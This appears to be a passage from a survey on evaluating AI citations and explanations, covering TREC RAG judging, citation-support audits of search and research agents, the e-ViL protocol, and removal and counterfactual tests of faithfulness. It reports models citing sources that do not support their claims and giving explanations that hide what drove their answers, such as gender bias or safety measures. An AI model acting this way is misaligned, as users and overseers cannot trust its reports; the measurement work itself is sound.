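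Human judges and GPT-4o both made clear mistakes. People overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and sometimes gave full support to claims that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already believed them. GPT-4o treated police and security specialists as the same, missed details at the end of sentences, and gave partial support to passages that only shared a theme with the claim.

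If two careful people would match on at most 70% of pairs, then 56% agreement with one person doesn't show that GPT-4o is much worse than a second person would be. Such limited agreement would also mean that the "correct" label in many datasets is one person's opinion. Rashkin and colleagues took the majority view of five raters for each item, which is expensive but shows which cases are clear and which are disputed. Asking a second language model is cheaper but less informative. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs (kappa 0.60 and 0.46) much more than the third human did, so language models may share tendencies and errors.

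### The 2025 results

TREC repeated the exercise in 2025 with longer questions and a different judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the model's labels with those of NIST's judges on 17 questions. They again found that the two sets of labels produced similar rankings, and they consider the model a reliable substitute for human judges for comparing whole systems.

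The LLM judge's scores were higher than the human ones for nearly every system. The best system's precision was 0.84 when people scored it and 0.95 when the model did. Another system's score rose from 0.49 with human scoring to 0.80 with the model, which moved it from 21st place to 6th. An LLM judge can therefore be good enough to compare systems that are far apart and still give a misleading estimate of how often citations are right.

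The 2025 results also show that support is only one part of a good answer. A system can score well on support by writing little and staying close to its sources. The system with the best-supported sentences fully covered 6% of the essential points its answers should have contained, the lowest share among the 20 systems whose coverage people checked by hand. The system with the best coverage, 39%, had a precision of only 0.36.

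### Are explanations logically valid?

Logical validity is stricter than the "according to" test, which lets a listener fill small gaps. An argument is valid only if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, so the hydrant fact leaves a gap until someone adds the premise that the red object is a hydrant.

Explanations written by people often have the same gap. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, checked explanations from three datasets that researchers use to train and evaluate models. Most looked coherent but were logically invalid. Some left out premises and others contained plain errors. A model trained to imitate these explanations will learn to leave out premises too. A model that gives a complete argument may match the recorded explanation less well.

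Theorem provers, programs that check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, can automate this check. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), a language model translated explanations into formal logic for a prover to check. When a proof failed, the model used the failed step to revise the explanation, and the prover ran again. For the hydrant answer, the proof would fail at the step that requires H(*a*), the premise that the red object is a hydrant.

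The main weakness of this method is the translation into logic. A proof may fail because the model translated a sound explanation badly, or succeed only because the model added a premise to make it work. A valid argument can also be useless, as when "people can use this object for fighting fires" is given as evidence for itself. Evidence that only makes an answer likely, such as a blurry photograph, counts as invalid by this standard however good it is. A prover is therefore most useful for finding missing premises, which a person can then check against the picture or the source.

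### How often deployed systems' sources support their claims

Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) was an early benchmark for deployed systems. Human raters found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from four search engines, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Those systems are long out of date, but TREC's precision and recall follow the same approach.

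Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, an automatic checker for medical answers. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five models answered them in January 2024. GPT-4 then checked each statement against every source in the answer, and the statement passed if any source supported it. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average.

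Even under this generous rule, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Answers averaged between four and five statements in a sample that a doctor checked. If unsupported statements were spread randomly, about four in five answers would contain at least one, so they seem to cluster in particular answers. The later journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gives similar figures for GPT-4o with web search.

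For news, the best evidence comes from human judges. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. The raters knew the subject well, but they worked for organisations with an interest in how AI systems use their reporting.

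*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research systems in August 2025. Research systems, often called deep research agents, search the web repeatedly and write a long report. The audit used 303 questions, 168 of them on debated issues and the rest from experts in various fields. GPT-5 judged about 80,000 pairs of statements and sources. On a sample of 100, its verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62).

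The audit recorded whether the system cited each source for each statement and whether the source supported that statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the source supported the statement. Among the research systems, GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1%. GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored 31.4%.

A separate score measures the share of relevant statements that none of the system's listed sources, cited or not, supported. For Perplexity's research mode this was 97.5%, although 58.0% of its citations were accurate. Both figures can be right because the system gave only about one citation for every five statements. The 97.5% figure may be somewhat too high. The checker left out about 15% of the web pages because it couldn't open them, so a statement that relied on one of those pages could count as unsupported.

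### Research agents in 2026

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They ran the models in their own research agent, so the results may differ from those of products AI companies sell. A program extracted each claim with its citation, opened the cited page, and passed the claim and the page to an LLM judge. The judge gave a point if the page supported or was consistent with the claim, and none if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the matter uncertain. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

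At least 94% of the links from the 11 commercial models worked, and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 38.9% to 76.8% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and an open-weight model scored lowest of all 14 models, at 24.4%. A reader who only checks that a cited page exists and looks relevant will therefore miss most of the errors.

When the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think this happens because the models confuse facts when they have too many sources. The scoring rule may also contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation. If longer searches lead to longer passages with fewer citations, more sentences will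 be checked against a source that was not meant to support them.

Research agents have scored much higher in other tests. On DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the difference probably comes mostly from the systems and the scoring rules. On a third benchmark, based on questions from Perplexity users, the best system's citation quality was 65%.

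How partial support is counted can by itself explain a gap this large. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real biomedical papers. An LLM judge found that the cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and didn't support it at all in 15.9%. The success rate is 37% if partial support counts as failure, 61% if it gets half credit, as at TREC, and 84% if it counts as success. The choice of judge also matters, though less. A second LLM judge found no support in 10.6% of cases.

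A model may state something true but cite the wrong paper for it, so a low rate doesn't mean that the same share of claims is false. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, although this doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. The error may occur in the last step, when the model attaches sources to claims, or much earlier. In research systems with several agents, one agent may misread a page and pass the mistake to the agent that writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes checking about 200 sentences from each agent in three open-source systems to find where such mistakes begin. The results would show a developer which part to repair, but someone reading the report would still have to open the source and look for the claim.

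## What do people measure when they rate an explanation?

Ratings of a free-text explanation mainly measure plausibility, or how convincing people find it. Raters can check a citation by comparing the claim with its source, but a free-text explanation often has no source, so researchers usually ask people to rate it. Depending on what the raters see and how the question is worded, the ratings can also measure whether the explanation supports the answer, but they can't show whether the model reached its answer the way the explanation describes.

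### The e-ViL protocol

Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, set up a common test for models that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence or so. Earlier researchers had used different questions and scoring formulas, so nobody could compare their results. The four models in the test are long out of date, but the protocol is unusually careful. It works as follows:

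1. For each model and each of three datasets, the researchers take 300 questions that the model answered correctly.
2. A rater sees the picture and the question and picks one of three possible answers. If the rater picks a wrong one, the researchers discard that rater's judgement.
3. The rater then reads two explanations of the correct answer, one by the model and one by a person, without knowing which is which.
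4. For each explanation, the rater answers the question "Given the image and the question, does the explanation justify the answer?" The choices are yes, weak yes, weak no and no, which count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.
5. The rater also marks any faults in the explanation.
6. Three raters judge each of the model's explanations, and the researchers average their scores.

The instructions advise raters to think of their own explanation before reading the two provided. They also state that repeating the answer doesn't count as explaining it.

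### How well human explanations score

One of the datasets, VQA-X, consists of questions about everyday photographs. When raters judged its human-written explanations, 66.3% of the ratings were yes, 25.1% weak yes, 4.5% weak no and 4.1% no. The score is therefore:

0.663 × 1 + 0.251 × 2/3 + 0.045 × 1/3 + 0.041 × 0 = 0.845

That is 84.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the second dataset, e-SNLI-VE, the model decides whether a photograph shows that a sentence is true, false, or neither. The third, VCR, has questions about film stills that require common sense about what people do and feel.

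| Source of the explanations | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| FME | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| People | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 |

The human scores are a more realistic reference point for the models than a perfect score, which people don't reach either. On VQA-X, the best model, e-UG, which Kayser and colleagues built themselves, is 13 points below people and 28.5 points below a perfect score. A model could also score higher than people, since some of the human explanations are poor.

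### What raters objected to

The most common fault, which raters marked in 23% to 26% of each model's explanations, was that the explanation didn't do enough to justify the answer. An example is saying that the sea is not calm "because it's cloudy". The clouds may be real, but the explanation lacks a premise, as in the hydrant example. Here the missing premise is one that links the clouds to the waves.

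Depending on the model, raters marked 16% to 25% of explanations as untrue to the picture and 7% to 14% as nonsense, such as "a man cannot be a man". e-UG's explanations misdescribed the picture least often, but they failed to justify the answer about as often as the other models' explanations did. Its lead therefore seems to come more from describing the picture accurately than from justifying the answer better.

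Kayser and colleagues also tested whether a program could replace the raters by measuring how similar each explanation was to the human-written one. They compared ten similarity measures with the ratings of 3,566 explanations, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank everything in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The best measure had a correlation of 0.293 overall. The highest correlation on each dataset ranged from 0.138 on VCR to 0.438 on VQA-X.

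Low correlations are unsurprising, because good explanations of the same answer can have little in common. Asked whether a girl is happy, one person may point to her smile and another to her team's latest goal, and both may be right. A program that compares the two explanations will find few shared words. Checking whether a supporting fact matches a recorded one has the same weakness.

### Convincing explanations from very little of the picture

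RVT had the second-highest average score, although its only information about the picture was a list of objects that another program had detected. One component used the list to answer the question, and a separate text generator then wrote the explanation from the list, the question and the answer. PJ-X and FME had much richer information about the picture but scored lower on average. Raters also marked explanations from PJ-X and FME as untrue to the picture slightly more often than RVT's (25.0% and 21.8%, compared with 20.4%).

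For one film still, the question was what one person was doing, and the answer was that he was confronting someone. RVT's explanation was that he had "a look of anger on his face". A list of objects doesn't include facial expressions, so the generator almost certainly took the anger from the word "confronting".

Kayser and colleagues then trained a version of the generator with no information about the picture. It did nearly as well as RVT on measures of text similarity. But those measures correlate poorly with people's ratings, and nobody rated this version's explanations, so people might have noticed a difference.

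Some questions make this kind of guessing easy. If a woman in a photograph is surfing, a generator can write that she is riding a wave on a surfboard without knowing anything else about the photograph. Raters who look at the photograph will see that the explanation is true and give it a high score.

### How the design affects the score

Having raters answer first makes them study the picture and keeps the explanation from influencing their view of the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found this kind of influence in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with its right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each answer. People then rated how likely the answer was from 1 to 5. An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by nearly half a point over the ratings other people gave without seeing an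 argument. The arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances in which the answer might be true.

Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people suspect it is less certain than they thought.

e-ViL uses only ratings from people who have already chosen the right answer. People who ask an AI system a question usually don't know the answer, so e-ViL scores may be a poor guide to how they would react to the same explanation.

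The wording of e-ViL's question requires raters to decide whether an explanation justifies the answer *given the image*, so in this respect it measures support as well as plausibility. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a surfboard, and the model explains the answer "surfing" by stating that a person is riding a wave. Someone who hasn't seen the photograph may find this convincing, but a rater who judges it against the image should reject it.

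Rating only correct answers means that each model is judged on a different set of questions. PJ-X answered 39.0% of the VCR questions correctly and e-UG 69.8%. The questions that PJ-X got right were probably easier on average, and perhaps easier to explain, so its explanation score may be too high. To account for accuracy, Kayser and colleagues also calculated an overall score by multiplying the explanation score by the share of correct answers. For e-UG on VQA-X, this is 71.5 × 0.805 = 57.6.

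The multiplication gives every explanation of a wrong answer a score of zero, which Kayser and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For example, a model shown a hydrant might answer that people use it to post letters and explain that it is a red post box. The explanation is false, but it may show a developer exactly where the model went wrong. The rule also means nobody rates how convincing the explanations of wrong answers are, although those are the most likely to mislead.

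Finally, the score depends on how much a weak yes counts. The human explanations in VQA-X would score 66.3 if only a full yes counted and 91.4 if a weak yes counted as much as a full one. Rankings are less sensitive to the scoring method. The model e-UG still came first when models were scored by how often raters judged their explanations at least as good as the human ones.

### When raters disagree

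An average score of 0.67 can come from three raters who each chose weak yes, or from two who chose yes and one who chose no. In the first case all three raters have a mild reservation, and in the second one rater thinks the explanation fails. The average doesn't show this difference, so it helps to report the individual ratings as well.

Some disagreement comes from the questions themselves. Three of the e-ViL researchers labelled 100 examples from e-SNLI-VE, and all three chose the same label for only 54. They disagreed, for example, about whether a face looked sad and how many people make a place crowded. The protocol discards raters who don't choose the official label, so it removes some reasonable disagreement before the rating starts.

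Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should keep this variation when a task is subjective. Two people may disagree about whether a message is hate speech because they have different backgrounds and values, and each may give a sound explanation. Comparing a model's explanation with only one of theirs would treat that person's view as the standard.

### LLM judges as raters

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers have started to use LLM judges for explanations, as they do for citations. How closely the judges' ratings match people's depends on the quality being rated. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human annotators on 192 explanations of image classifications. Their ratings correlated at 0.92 for conciseness and 0.90 for comprehensibility, both of which a judge can assess from the text alone.

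Trustworthiness is harder to judge. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, rated it similarly, but the ratings from a third, Gemma 3 27B, had almost no correlation with those of either. None of the three judges' ratings correlated significantly with those of people in a user study. But some of those correlations were around 0.5, so the study may have been too small to detect moderate agreement.

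In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictions based on tables of data, such as whether a customer will leave a phone company. GPT-5.4 rated the explanations on eight criteria, including clarity, faithfulness and how much they would help someone act. For four of the explanations, the researchers compared its ratings with those of 48 people and found an overall correlation of 0.693.

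That figure may overstate the agreement. It pools all eight criteria, so it rises if people and GPT-5.4 both tend to rate clarity higher than transparency, even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer. The correlations for single criteria ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for helping someone act, where the two rankings were nearly opposite. Each is based on only four explanations, so none is reliable.

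LLM judges also seem easier to persuade than people. Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment with 17 language models, and arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice the increase seen in people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that judge answers about pictures, tested with explanations rewritten using 41 persuasion techniques.

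Another approach replaces the rating with a task. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), five people read a question and a model's reasoning, without the picture, and had to work out the answer. They arrived at the model's answer in 86.2% of 250 cases, and an LLM judge did so in 94.3%. This tests whether the reasoning leads to the answer, which is less subjective than whether the reasoning is good. But reasoning that invents details of the picture can pass, because nobody checks it against the picture.

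### Why ratings can't establish faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. To judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, people would need to know that reasoning, and if they knew it they wouldn't need the explanation. They can only compare the explanation with the reasons they would give themselves, which measures plausibility. Nor can people write a set of correct explanations to score the model against, because they can record good reasons for an answer but don't know the model's reasons.

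A low rating is also poor evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. If a model explains a photograph of a surfing dog by mentioning a person on a surfboard, it may have mistaken the dog for a person, in which case the explanation is faithful, or it may have written what people usually write about surfing. Raters will mark the explanation as untrue to the picture either way.

In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) tested how little an explanation's text might depend on the process behind the answer. He retrained the e-UG model so that the part that writes explanations received the question and the answer but nothing from inside the part that answers. By a standard measure of text similarity, its explanations scored 21.6 on VQA-X, compared with 20.6 for his copy of the complete model. On e-SNLI-VE, both scored 19.2. Ambsdorf didn't collect human ratings, but he noticed that the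 retrained version invented details and gave some absurd explanations, such as writing that nobody can be in a diner and a restaurant at once when the picture showed someone riding a horse.

Asking raters directly about faithfulness doesn't solve the problem. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 how closely each explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. They then removed the inputs ranked most important in the explanation and measured how much the model's output changed. The correlation between the ratings and this change was −0.127, when it should have been clearly positive if the ratings tracked the test. The removal test has its own weaknesses, so this doesn't prove the ratings wrong, but it does show that a confident rating of faithfulness can't replace a test on the model.

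Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies to people who have only the explanation and the answer. A developer who knows that RVT received only a list of objects can tell that the angry look didn't come from the picture. Raters who don't know how the system works could not reach that conclusion, however many of them there were.

### Plausibility and usefulness

Plausibility is still worth measuring when the explanation is meant to teach or communicate. A child who asks why the red object is for fighting fires needs a true explanation they can understand, and it doesn't have to describe how the model arrived at "firefighting". Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the explanations models write for their own output don't describe the process that produced it but can still promote critical thinking. He proposes calling them "exoplanations" to make clear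 that they come from outside that process.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add a third standard, actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. A clear and faithful explanation can still fail if it is too technical or irrelevant to the user's task. They propose three uses: putting technical explanations into plain language, giving decision-makers arguments to weigh, and presenting a group with several points of view. Their position paper offers no experiments to show that explanations help in these ways.

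They describe actionability as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

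Usefulness needs a different test from plausibility, because people may be wrong about what helps them. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest giving some people the explanation and others none, then comparing how accurate their decisions are, how well their confidence matches that accuracy, and how long they take.

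## Does the answer change when the fact is removed or altered?

A more direct way to find out whether a model used a fact is to remove or change the fact and run the model again. Researchers call this an intervention. It works on any system that accepts edited input, including commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for testing a rationale. Let p(x) be the model's confidence in its original answer given the whole input x, and let r be the rationale.

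- Sufficiency score = p(x) − p(r)
- Comprehensiveness score = p(x) − p(x without r)

A small sufficiency score counts in the rationale's favour because it means the model is still confident when given only the rationale. A large comprehensiveness score also counts in the rationale's favour because it means the model is less confident without the rationale.

Suppose a model receives the hydrant question with three sentences in place of the photograph:

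- A: The red object is a fire hydrant.
- B: People can use fire hydrants for fighting fires.
- C: The city repaired the pavement last spring.

The confidences in this table are invented. The question stays in the input throughout.

| Sentences the model receives | Confidence in "firefighting" (invented) |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.86 |
| B | 0.55 |
| C | 0.25 |

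If the rationale is A and B, the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which are both good. If the rationale is B alone, both scores are poor. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 because B doesn't identify the red object. The comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 because the model still has A and learned in training what hydrants are for.

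Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after losing its supposed reason.

As a baseline, DeYoung and colleagues also calculated the scores for randomly chosen words. For film reviews, they tested LIME, a method that finds important words by making many random changes to a text and fitting a simple model to the results. They averaged the scores over rationales of different lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. LIME's words had a comprehensiveness score of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words, and a sufficiency score of 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words. Words chosen using the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, matched human rationales better than LIME's did, but removing those words lowered the model's confidence less (a comprehensiveness score of 0.129).

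### When other evidence gives the same answer

An answer is *overdetermined* when the model has more than one sufficient reason for it. Removing one then changes little, even if the model used it. Sentence B is an example, because the same fact is also in the model's memory.

A second sentence in the input can have the same effect. Suppose a different model has no memory of hydrants, and its input also contains sentence D, "Firefighters connect their hoses to hydrants." With invented figures again, its confidence is 0.90 with both B and D, 0.87 without B, 0.88 without D, and 0.30 without either. B and D seem not to matter when tested separately, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.03 and 0.02, but removing both gives a score of 0.60.

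Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents contain copies of a fact that a benchmark doesn't record as evidence. In one report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and in the text on both page 7 and page 34, but the benchmark records only the page 7 chart. Of the 154 questions in the main sample, 19.5% had at least one unrecorded copy. Claude, a language model, searched for the copies, and human reviewers found that it had missed some, which suggests the true figure is 30% to 33%.

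The researchers then covered the evidence with grey boxes and asked the questions again. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Recorded evidence covered | Every known copy covered | Recorded evidence covered, no known copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
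| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the recorded evidence, but became wrong when they covered every copy of the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area had a much smaller effect. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers selected questions whose facts had copies. Some answers also stayed correct because the researchers had missed a copy, such as a value visible in a figure.

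Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse. Removing one passage shows whether the model needs that passage, and removing every copy of the fact shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither method answers the third question, which is which copy of the fact the model read.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Deletion can also produce text unlike anything the model was trained on. If an experimenter deletes the important words from "The red object is a fire hydrant", the model might receive "The is a". Its confidence may fall because the fact is missing or because the sentence is broken. The sufficiency test is especially prone to this problem because it often removes nearly all the text.

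One remedy is to mark where words were removed, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) did in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked models to list the words needed for an answer, then replaced those words with a marker meaning "redacted". The instructions explained the marker and allowed "unknown" as an answer. If the list was faithful, the model should no longer have been able to answer. They also asked models to edit a text so that their answer would change, then checked in a new session whether it did. The results depended on the task. Llama 2 70B's edits passed the test only for film reviews, and its word lists passed only for two of the other three tasks.

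Another remedy is to replace the information with something equally natural. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models choose a financial adviser for a client and name the three client details that mattered most. For two Claude models, replacing the first-named detail with a very different value changed the choice 61.5% of the time, and replacing the third changed it 32.2% of the time. Setting the same details to "unknown" changed the choice 53.1% and 25.4% of the time. The first-named detail had a larger effect than the third under both methods, though replacing a detail changed the choice more often than setting it to "unknown".

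Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an edit as harmless as removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that some models give different answers to the same input on different runs. A removal test therefore needs repeated runs of the original question and a comparison with irrelevant edits of similar size.

### What a changed or unchanged answer establishes

If removing a fact changes the answer much more often than those comparisons do, the answer depended on the fact in that input. But the model may not have applied the fact as a reader would, since association alone could produce the same result.

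An unchanged answer shows only that the model could reach it without the fact, given everything else it had. The experimenter has to rule out other copies of the fact and the model's memory of it before treating the unchanged answer as evidence that the model didn't use the fact. Tao and colleagues did much of this by rebuilding questions with invented names, so that the model couldn't have memorised the facts.

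Failed tests of explanations should be interpreted with similar care. Madsen and colleagues note that a model that fails under one prompt might explain itself faithfully under another. They still consider a single failing prompt a serious problem, because ordinary users may not question the explanation they get.

### Replacing the fact with a false one

An experimenter can also change the hydrant fact to "People can use fire hydrants for storing ice." Unlike deletion, this makes the text conflict with the model's memory. A model that answers "storing ice" took its answer from the text, while one that still answers "firefighting" probably relied on memory.

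Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages. The method works as follows:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it throughout the passages with a false number.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, count it as coming from memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

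Among the claims the test could classify, the share that came from memory rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2% for the smallest model tested to 13.3% for the largest. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. All six models have at most about 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The result also depends on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its memory for 4.6% of claims when the altered date was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. Ice storage in hydrants is therefore a poor choice of falsehood, because a model may reject an absurd passage even though it would have used a sensible one.

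The test is also easy to get wrong. In an early version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. Models that took the original year from the title seemed to be using memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model also flagged the conflict, giving both the false number and the one from its memory and adding that the source looked wrong.

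A model that follows an altered passage shows that it can take its answer from the text. When the passage is true, the text and the model's memory agree, so either may be enough to produce the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the number without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. Knowing a fact is therefore poor evidence that the model answered from memory.

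### Testing the factors that a model names

Pawar and colleagues ran similar tests on explanations from eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Besides making the 100 adviser choices, the models rated the risk of 100 prompts, some containing jailbreak attempts or harmful requests, and named the three features that had most influenced each rating.

For each factor, the *necessity* score is the share of three trials in which changing or removing it altered the output. The *sufficiency* score is the share in which keeping that factor while hiding the others preserved the output. A high sufficiency score is good here, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

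The order in which models named their factors agreed only partly with these scores. The average rank correlation was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency in adviser choices, and 0.431 and 0.580 in risk ratings. Models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

In 57.6% of adviser choices, at least one detail the model didn't name had a higher necessity score than the lowest-scoring detail it did name. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it compares the highest score among at least 15 unnamed details with the lowest among three named ones, and scores based on three trials are noisy. For risk ratings, the figure was 25.8%, but each prompt contained only three or four risk features, so a model could leave out very few.

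GPT-5.4 chose its factors better when it reasoned more. In adviser choices, the share of responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the factors improved less consistently.

### Inserted words and changed concepts

A free-text explanation may not point to any part of the input that can be deleted, so Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023 inserting a word into the question instead. If the word changes the answer but the new explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. For example, adding "rusty" before "red object" might change the answer from "firefighting" to "decoration" while the explanation mentions only the object's shape.

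A model can easily pass this test by repeating the whole question in its explanation. To address this, Siegel and colleagues (2024) developed a test that, as *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) describes it, inserts random adjectives and adverbs and correlates how far each one shifts the output with whether the explanation mentions it. Mentioning every word earns no credit, because the explanation must distinguish words that matter from words that don't.

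Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed whole concepts instead of words. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials when asked which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

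Their full method compares two quantities for each concept:

- The *causal effect* is how far the model's distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's probability before the change and q its probability after. The researchers average this over the possible changes.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence, for the original and changed questions together.

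The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in a question. Here is a hydrant example with invented figures, in which the model's original confidence in "firefighting" is 0.90 and all other answers count as one:

| Change | New confidence | Causal effect | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant to post box | 0.05 | 1.99 | 95% |
| Red to yellow | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0% |
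| Pavement to grass | 0.88 | 0.002 | 10% |

For the colour, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The explanations never mention that colour matters, yet the correlation across the three concepts is 0.94. Because the score can be high even when the explanations leave out something important, it is useful to check each concept as well as the total.

Matton and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found that some explanations hid the influence of bias and others hid that of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer.

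McMillan and colleagues used the same measure on three other models, with 20 test questions from each of two datasets. On the bias questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.613, Llama 3 70B 0.683 and Llama 3 8B 0.658. On the medical questions, the scores were 0.169, 0.217 and 0.286. The 90% confidence intervals for all three medical scores include zero. The intervals for the bias questions are also very wide (0.319 to 0.913 for GPT-4.1-mini). The data are too sparse to rank the models.

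The method also depends on a second language model to identify the concepts, change them and read the explanations. If that model changes "nurse" to "surgeon" and adjusts the candidates' skills to fit, the experiment has changed two things at once. *LIBERTy* (2026) avoids such edits by generating its test texts from a causal model that fully specifies how the concepts affect one another. Researchers can then change one concept, work out exactly what should follow, and generate the matching text.

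### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test an explanation by giving the model a hint that contradicts it. If the model relied on the content of the explanation, the contradiction should shift its answer. An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), gives an example in which a model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "no", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A second language model writes the opposite statement, that similar poles pull each other closer. The first model answers "yes" when that statement is added to the question.

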